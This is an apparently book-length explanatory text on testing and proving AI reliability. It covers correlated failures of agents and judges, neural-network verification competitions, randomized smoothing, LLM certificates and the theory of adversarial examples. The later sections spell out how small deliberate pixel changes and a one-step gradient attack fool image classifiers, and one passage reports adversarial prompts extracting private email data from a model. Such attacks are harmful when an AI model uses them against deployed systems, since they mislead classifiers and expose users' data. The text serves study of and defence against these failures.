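In a chain where every agent must succeed, shared failures instead raise the success rate. Two agents that each succeed 90 per cent of the time will both succeed on 81 per cent of tasks if they fail independently, on 90 per cent if they always fail together, and on 80 per cent if they never do. With four agents that each succeed 75 per cent of the time, the chain could fail on every task, because each agent could fail on a different quarter of the tasks. Like Butler and Finelli, Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that joint behaviour has to be measured. In one four-agent chain, more measurements of joint behaviour raised the success rate they could guarantee from 25 to 41 per cent.

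An automated judge that shares a model's errors will also mark them as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the judged models' accuracy.

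Using a judge from another company may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. The correlation between leading judges and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate, so a developer may have to accept a less accurate judge to get a more independent one.

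### What the extra parts add

The component that combines the models' answers, called the voter, can fail too. If it fails with probability v and the majority is wrong with probability m, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)m, so adding models can never bring the failure probability below v. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, estimated these quantities for three models that read official hazard codes for nine chemicals from web pages. The majority vote did better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best one, and a voter that failed 5 per cent of the time would have erased most of the vote's advantage over the middle one. If the two weaker models had failed independently, they would have been expected to fail together about three times on the harder pages, but the vote failed only once. With so little data, assuming independence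 can also be too pessimistic.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader case against relying on extra parts. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A safety device adds more parts and connections. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

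Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. Crews trained constantly and checked each other's work. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Redundancy worked there partly because people with different jobs watched the same events.

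The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an accident can be both inevitable in the long run and very rare. A good safety record can't rule out an eventual accident, for the same reason that Butler and Finelli's hundred-year test can't. Carriers also have some slack, since a pilot coming in to land can go around and try again. Two copies of one model that pass work to each other in seconds lack both this slack and the crew's variety of training.

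Pan and colleagues describe how the layout of a group of agents affects the way it fails. A long chain can lose important details at each handoff, a central coordinator that fails can bring down everything connected to it, and agents that all talk to each other can agree on something false. But most of the evidence comes from simulated tasks or faults that researchers inserted, so it doesn't show how often these failures happen in actual use.

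### A simple second channel

Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to bound a two-channel system's probability of failure without assuming that the channels fail independently. As Burns and Littlewood explain it, either channel can keep the system safe. Channel A does everything and is complex, so engineers claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B does only the essential safety job and is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. The assessor estimates A's probability of failure on demand and the probability that B is *not* perfect. The system's probability of failure on demand is at most the product of these two probabilities.

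For example, if A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a one-in-100 chance that B is imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. Both channels can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the demand, so a hard input can't make A's failure and B's imperfection coincide. The bound assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

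The assessor still has to justify both numbers. One misunderstanding could make both estimates too optimistic, and an error in the requirements could make both channels fail. Burns and Littlewood apply the method to programs that must meet deadlines, and they assume the deadlines are right. The gain also depends on strong evidence that B is perfect, since a 50% chance of that would only halve the bound.

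The approach suits a system with a simple safe action, such as shutting down a reactor. A large learned model could run the reactor while a short program, which engineers can analyse completely, shuts it down if the temperature gets too high. For an agent that books train tickets, a short program could block any payment above £200, but it wouldn't detect a ticket booked for the wrong day.

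## Can a learned system be proved safe instead of tested?

Engineers would need far fewer tests if they could analyse a learned model as completely as a short shutdown program. A proof covers every input in its stated set, including the rarest. Researchers have been producing such proofs for neural networks for about a decade, mostly for small networks and narrow properties.

### What a proof covers

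ACAS Xu is a collection of 45 small neural networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. Researchers check properties such as, roughly, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

A proof of this property needs the exact limit, a range for each of the five inputs, and a mathematical description of the network. It covers only inputs within those ranges, so it wouldn't rule out a backdoor triggered by other inputs. It also doesn't show that the sensors measure distance correctly or that the advice is wise.

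Even the description of the network can be slightly wrong, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that when an output is extremely close to the limit, whether it counts as a violation can depend on numerical details of how the network is run.

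### Why no method is fast on every network

Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs a negative number. The same is true of any other yes-or-no question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, and it isn't what makes an ordinary neural network hard to verify, since such a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. It matters more for an agent that can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory.

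For ordinary networks, the obstacle to proving safety is computing time. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. (A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise.) A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Here the solution is a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but showing that none exists may mean working through an enormous number of cases.

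Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows the difficulty. Suppose the puzzle has true-or-false variables A, B and C, coded as 1 or 0, and one clue is "A or not B or C". The sum s = A + (1 − B) + C is 0 if the clue is false and at least 1 if it is true, so ReLU(1 − s) is 1 for a false clue and 0 for a true one. A network that adds up these units for all the clues and subtracts the total from 1 outputs 1 only if every clue is true. (Extra units rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) Deciding whether the output can reach 1 therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

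If NP-complete problems have no fast general method, as most computer scientists believe, every verifier will be slow on some networks, though those may not be the networks people care about. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes 100 puzzle networks of this kind with up to 100 variables, which allow up to about 10^30 combinations. Ladner and colleagues report that four of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100, with an average time limit of under two minutes per network. Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

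### A network small enough to check by hand

A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and its output is y = h1 + h2. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The simplest method bounds the values at each step of the network in turn. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows for h1 and h2 both being 1, which can't happen because h1 is positive only when x1 > x2 and h2 only when x2 > x1.

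Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, then h1 = 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.

A unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within the range under study. Once we assume a sign, the unit becomes linear, and once every unit has a sign, the whole network is linear and easy to check. With k undecided units, there are 2^k combinations of signs to check. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network would have about 2 × 10^90 if they were all undecided. But many units keep the same sign throughout the range, and many combinations are impossible, such as h1 and h2 both being positive.

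*Linear bound propagation* avoids much of the splitting by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which touches it at both ends. So h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x1 and x2 and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting. For a range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound, and a tool can adjust α to get the tightest result.

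These lines are not always enough. Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than x1 + x2. When both inputs are 0, y and x1 + x2 are both 0, but the lines show only that y is at most 1. Splitting into cases works here too. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then y = x1 − x2, which can't exceed x1 + x2 because x2 is never negative. If x2 is larger, the same argument works with x1 and x2 swapped.

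A *branch-and-bound* tool first computes bounds for the whole range, using a method that is quick to run. If these don't prove the property, it splits the problem in two, by dividing the range of an input or by fixing the sign of an undecided unit, and computes new and usually tighter bounds for each part. It discards the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. Most tools also search for counterexamples. With good bounds, a few splits may be enough, but in the worst case the number of cases to check grows exponentially.

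### How large a network can the tools handle?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds and branch-and-bound, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems (95 per cent). In 2026 the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 (94 per cent).

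A problem counts as solved whether the answer is a proof of safety or a counterexample. In 2026, the winner's answers included 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Many of the problems are about whether a classifier keeps the same label when its inputs change slightly. Others are about whether a network's plan for a power grid stays close to the grid's limits, or whether a controller keeps a drone stable. The table shows the winner's results on five of the 2026 benchmarks.

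| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools have made real progress on ACAS Xu. Early attempts took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

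The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every problem for VGG-16 but left over a third unsolved for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves few units undecided. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Part of the difference comes from the choice of problems, because the contributors of the transformer problems removed images that a simple method could already verify and images for which they had found a counterexample.

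The sentence classifiers come closest to language, and they show how a proof can fail to cover what people care about. A separate model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box containing the lists for a sentence and a set of generated paraphrases. Paraphrases outside that set may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample inside the box may also be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces.

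Frontier language models are far larger than any of these networks. Their developers mostly don't publish parameter counts, but Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and over ten million times as many as the small vision transformers.

### What certified accuracy costs

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no change within a stated limit alters the label. Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The best result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, was 66.0 per cent when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, and 35.5 per cent when it could change by up to 8.

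These networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered photos. The network with 66.0 per cent certified accuracy classifies 83.5 per cent of them correctly, and the one with 35.5 per cent certified accuracy classifies 57.2 per cent correctly. Ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent.

Certified accuracy can also understate how robust a network is. A wider network with the 2-step limit had higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower one, at 85.4 per cent, but lower certified accuracy, at 60.3 per cent. With 1,000 seconds for each image, the verifier still ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the images for the wider network and 6.6 per cent for the narrower one. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the wider network would be robust on more images, 74.6 per cent against 72.6.

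### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is also a program and can contain faults. The VNN-COMP organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they usually have no independent way to confirm a reported proof.

The SoundnessBench benchmark tests the verifiers on problems with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. In 2025 all 50 of its problems had a counterexample, but the tool NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of them, and another tool, CORA, for 18. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition in two ways, which differed in how strictly they checked counterexamples. The stricter method gave points for these 30 wrong answers.

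SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs, made many more mistakes. It reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not a sound proof. Under the more tolerant scoring, 403 of its answers on the sentence classifiers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The tolerance matters because the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses the output limit by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it can no longer be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof. The winner received one penalty that year, on SoundnessBench.

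In the 2026 results, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT got full marks because no tool found a counterexample, but its claim is difficult to judge. Kaulen and colleagues had warned that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because most of the problems with counterexamples had been filtered out.

The organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would also help with tools whose code nobody has read closely. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with an AI coding agent. It received no penalties in the regular track, which is encouraging but is only evidence from testing.

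### Guarantees from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. The method makes thousands of copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy, and returns the most common label. Two nearly identical images have nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so the share of copies given each label can change only gradually as the image changes.

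Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2019 exactly how far the image can move before the winning label could change. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label wins at least a share pA of the votes, and the next label wins at most pB. The answer then stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value, in standard deviations, that a normally distributed number falls below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If we know only pA, we can set pB to its largest possible value, 1 − pA, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

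The simpler formula comes from the worst case, in which all the images with the top label lie on one side of a flat boundary. If an image is at distance d from the boundary, its noisy copies stay on the right side with probability pA = Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Solving for d gives d = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the image moved that far towards the boundary, its noisy copies would be split evenly between the two sides.

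Nobody knows pA exactly, so it has to be estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. If all n copies get the same label, the most we can claim with 99.9 per cent confidence is that pA is at least 0.001^(1/n), or about 1 − 6.9/n. This is the clean-run calculation again, with 6.9 in place of 3 because of the higher confidence. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius that each number of copies can support is:

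| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99999931 | 2.41 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to ten million takes 100 times as much computation but increases the radius by only about a quarter. More noise would increase the radius for the same vote but make the images harder to recognise. The guarantee applies to the result of the vote, not to a single run of the network, and a label that is guaranteed not to change can still be wrong.

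Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet photos at a radius of 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by removing the noise with a second model before classifying the image. If a change of size 0.5 is spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, each value changes by only about a third of one step on a 255-step scale.

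Smoothing works for networks of any size, provided there is enough computing power to run them thousands of times per answer. Its guarantee is hard to extend to text because replacing a word is not a small numerical change, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### What certificates for language models certify

A language model has too many possible inputs even to list. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only send prompts and read the answers may have to try every prompt in the set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

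Agarwal and colleagues instead try to translate the model into a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse because algorithms already exist for comparing such automata and checking their properties. A weighted automaton reads a text one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states and multiplies numerical weights along the way. The researchers first rewrite the transformer's attention step, which combines information from earlier tokens, as a running calculation, and then approximate this calculation with an automaton.

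So far the translation covers a transformer with one layer and texts of limited length, while large language models have dozens of layers. The method also needs the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens each, there are about 6 × 10^18 combinations. Any proof about the automaton would apply to the original model only as far as the approximation was accurate.

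*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods which analyse a network's parameters don't suit modern language models, because these methods scale badly, give imprecise bounds and need access that companies don't provide. Since any modern language model will fail on some prompts, *Lumos* instead certifies how often the model behaves well.

Lumos is a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. To test conversations, for example, a user can build a network of harmful questions with links between similar ones, and Lumos follows random paths through it. The program draws prompts independently, checks each response, and calculates, with say 95 per cent confidence, a range for the true rate of good behaviour.

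Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, gave safe driving advice at most 10 per cent of the time in scenarios with a right turn in the rain. They also found with 95 per cent confidence that a small Qwen-3 model had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. For the second result, they combined sampling with a verifier that analyses the whole range of replies the model might give to each prompt.

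Both results certify that a model is unsafe, which takes few samples when failures are common. Certifying that failures are rare takes many samples with no failures, as in any statistical test, and the result depends on the chosen distribution and the method used to judge responses. Chaudhary and colleagues call this kind of guarantee the strongest attainable for real deployments, which may be true, but it doesn't cover attackers who choose inputs outside the certified distribution.

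Another approach is to verify the ordinary software around the model rather than the model itself. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), an agent can only propose actions. A small program checks each proposal against written conditions before anything happens, and Lean, a computer proof checker, confirms that the conditions hold.

In a trial on a controlled file system, this check blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, well short of the 95 per cent target set in advance. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 per cent. The check blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. The proofs were sound, but a third of the unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't cover them. The logs showed which conditions needed extending.

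Koomullil also tested a check that compares each claim in an answer with the retrieved documents. It caught every contradiction inserted into the test questions and wrongly blocked 6.4 per cent of the other answers. But it relies on a language model to judge whether a document supports or contradicts a claim. The proof covers only what the software does with those judgements, so if the model misreads a drug label, a dangerous recommendation can still pass. The work is a single-author preprint, and Koomullil revised the hypotheses for this trial several times before the final run.

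### Can anyone specify harm?

VNN-COMP mostly checks a network's output in isolation. Sasaki et al. report on a sister competition in which the network is part of a modelled system, so its outputs affect its later inputs. Such a proof can show that a car keeps a safe distance for a certain time, provided that the real car and road follow the model's equations.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this approach to much more capable AI, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier must produce a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof could put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead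 of ruling harm out.

Critics object that nobody can write an adequate specification of harm in the world. The bakery's agent, for example, posted a retired teacher's phone number. To prove that it would never harm an outsider, somebody would have to define such harm in terms of the agent's messages. The definition would have to cover a wrong phone number, an insult, a leaked secret, and an order that leaves the next village without flour. The world model would need to predict what two hundred millers do when they read an advertisement. An error in the definition or the world model could make the proof worthless, even if every line of the proof were correct. Koomullil doesn't attempt such proofs, because they would require "a formalization of the world".

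Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to cover only particular serious outcomes, so it doesn't need a complete theory of harm. A proof for a narrow task also needs only a model of the relevant part of the world. For the bakery, a short program could check that every phone number in a message matches the bakery's records, and engineers could prove that the program works. The check would have protected the teacher, but not somebody insulted in the same message.

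Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that the world model should include its own uncertainty. If the system's surroundings stop matching the model, a monitor can switch to a simpler and safer backup. Like the simple second channel in a reactor, the backup needs a safe action to fall back on, and the monitor has to detect the mismatch in time. They expect AI to help write the models and specifications, which people could inspect more easily than a network's parameters. But a world model that covered most of what a general assistant can affect might be too large for anyone to check.

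Proving safety looks most promising where engineers already have good equations and a short list of outcomes to avoid, as with aircraft, power grids and reactors. For a general assistant, I expect proofs to cover specific actions, such as payments and file deletions, long before they cover harm in general.

The lack of a specification is a problem for testing as well as for proof, because both need some account of what counts as a failure. But a person watching a test can recognise a harm that nobody had written down, while a verifier checks only the properties that somebody has given it. A tester who read the bakery's advertisement, for example, might have called the number.

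## Why do small deliberate changes defeat models that pass their tests?

Many of the proofs in the verification competition concern whether an image classifier keeps its label when somebody changes the image very slightly. Researchers took up this question after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed how badly ordinary networks did on it. Szegedy's team took photos that a network classified correctly and searched by computer for the smallest pixel change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. People could hardly see the changes, but the network labelled a series of different photos "ostrich". The search succeeded on every network and image they tried.

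Random changes did far less damage than deliberate ones. One small network read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misread every digit. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the network classified about half of them correctly.

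Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. This does not explain why there should be a pocket next to every image. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training images, so the cause could not be only a quirk of one network. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right.

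### Many small changes that add up

The simplest explanation needs only a linear classifier. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses class A if the total score is above zero and class B if it is below. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε and wants to lower the score. He subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of that weight, so the total reduction is

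ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each change stays the same as n grows, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

For example, if every weight is 1 or −1 and ε is 0.01, the attacker can shift the score by 10 with 1,000 inputs and by 1,500 with 150,000 inputs. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each of the 150,000 inputs moves up or down by 0.01 on a coin toss, the score typically shifts by 0.01 × √150,000, or about 4.

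Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are close enough to linear for many small changes to add up to a large one. Their attack calculates which direction of change in each pixel would make the network's answer worse, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in that direction in a single step. With ε at 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although people can still read such digits easily. A more complex network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. Training a larger version on altered digits reduced the error rate on them to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86 and 90 per cent, as would be expected if random changes tend to cancel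 out.

*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out a gap in this argument. The change an attacker needs depends on how far the input is from the boundary between the classes. If an image has 150 times as many pixels and a score 150 times as high, the extra pixels don't help the attacker. They help when the model relies on many faint clues, so that the score is high enough for ordinary accuracy but low compared with εmn.

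Networks are also less linear than Goodfellow and colleagues assumed. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version usually lie on different pieces, and that there are more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the strict form of their explanation. Small effects could still add up across many pieces if the pieces have roughly similar slopes, and the success of a one-step attack suggests that they often do.

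### How a rare error can be close to everything

A second explanation doesn't depend on how the model works. In a space with many dimensions, a set can be very small and still lie close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*.

On a globe, a cap around the North Pole that covers 1 per cent of the surface reaches only to about 78 degrees north. A point on the equator is about 1.37 times the globe's radius from the nearest part of the cap, measured along the surface. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers the same share of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

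On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates. It roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the cap that covers 1 per cent of the sphere starts at a height of about 2.33/√n. A typical point has to move only about that far to reach it.

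Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this geometry to bound the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. A cap is the best case for the defender, because any other set of the same size is at least as close to the average point. The best possible average distance is thus about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in randomized smoothing. On a sphere of radius 1 this gives:

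| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 150,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.0060 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.0096 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.0123 |

Making 10,000 times fewer errors only about doubles a model's distance. To reach the 0.104 that a 1 per cent error rate allows in 500 dimensions, a model working in 150,000 dimensions, roughly the number of colour values in a typical ImageNet photo, would need an error rate below one in 10^350, which no test could confirm.

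Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. By the usual calculation for a test with no errors, this supports a claim of fewer than one error in about 6.7 million. They then searched for errors by moving along the inner sphere, so that the right answer never changed, and found them at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

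So the test result was correct, and the network was still easy to attack. A failure rate measures how much of the input space the errors occupy, but how easy an attack is depends on the distance to the nearest error. On this sphere, the failure rate limits how large that distance can be.

The limit disappears only if the model makes no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, designed for this task, on fresh points throughout and proved that its solution was perfect. The same network trained on a million points also made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires, and attacks on it succeeded.

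### Errors in noise as a warning of attacks

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of real photos, so Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied a distribution they could create. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in a photo and measured the share μ of noisy copies that the model got wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error is σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) away from the original photo, as in randomized smoothing.

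Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to each of the 3,072 colour values in a small CIFAR-10 photo moves the image a distance of about 5.5. If the model gets 1 per cent of these noisy copies wrong and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. An attacker can find an error so much closer because they can move the image straight towards the boundary, while random noise moves it mostly parallel to the boundary.

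A network's boundary isn't flat, but Ford and colleagues found that the distances for several image classifiers came close to this prediction. This pattern is empirical and could fail for other models, but a theorem about the noisy copies holds for every model. If a model gets 1 per cent of the copies wrong, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

This is the clearest link between random and deliberate failures, but the random failures occur on noisy images. If a model's operational profile contains only clean photos, a tester has to add the noise on purpose. Ford and colleagues recommend testing with noise because it is much easier than searching for the nearest error. They tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had reduced errors in noise either.

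Training on deliberately altered images reduced errors in noise, and training on heavy noise made attacks somewhat harder. Goodfellow and colleagues found that noise didn't help, possibly because theirs was no larger than the attack itself. But a network trained on deliberately altered images was only 55 per cent accurate on photos with severely changed contrast, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary network. One MNIST network also became more robust to small deliberate changes without improving in noise.

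### Too few examples

A model may also be fragile because it was trained on enough data to be accurate but not enough to be robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this can happen in a simple setting.

Suppose images have 10,000 pixels. In class A, each pixel averages either 1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern, and in class B the pattern is reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 6 hides the pattern in any one pixel. A linear classifier takes its weights from the pixel values of a single training image from class A. Each weight is mostly noise, but the small correct parts add up to a score of about 10,000 for a new image from class A. Noise typically shifts this score by about 3,650, so the classifier is right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

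The attacker can also exploit the noise in the weights. The weights average nearly 5 in size, so changing every pixel by ε can shift the score by nearly 50,000ε. A change of about 0.2 per pixel is enough to bring a typical image to the boundary. If the learner averages 36 images instead, most of the noise cancels out, the average size of the weights falls to about 1.2, and the attacker needs a change of almost 0.9 per pixel. With perfect weights, the attacker would need a change of 1, which really does put the image halfway between the classes.

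Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning method can avoid this problem in their mathematical model. One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy in any number of dimensions d, but the number needed for accuracy under attacks of a fixed size grows roughly as √d.

The result depends on the data, however. If every pixel is either 1 or −1, as in a black-and-white drawing, the classifier can round each pixel to the nearer value before using it. Rounding removes any small change, so one training example is again enough. This may explain why researchers made faster progress on MNIST, whose images are almost black and white. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist attacks had a robust accuracy of 47 per cent on test photos, about 50 points lower than on its training photos. That gap fits the theory, though it doesn't show how many more training photos would close it.

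### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, concluded that a model can also be too small to be robust. They measured robustness by the *Lipschitz constant*, L, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples with d inputs each, they proved that L must be at least about

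√(nd/p).

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits. The bound applies when a model fits its training data closely enough to fit some of the random noise in the labels.

The proof starts with a single smooth function. In a high-dimensional space, a function with a small L has nearly the same value at almost every point, which is concentration of measure again, so the chance that it fits n noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. So one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

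MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. By the usual rule of thumb, 60,000 parameters are enough to fit them, but at that size the bound requires L to be at least 28. For L to be 1, the model needs about 47 million parameters. A hundredfold increase in parameters lowers the minimum L tenfold, so the bound allows larger models to be more robust. A large model may still have a large L, however, so experiments are needed to show how size has affected attacks in practice.

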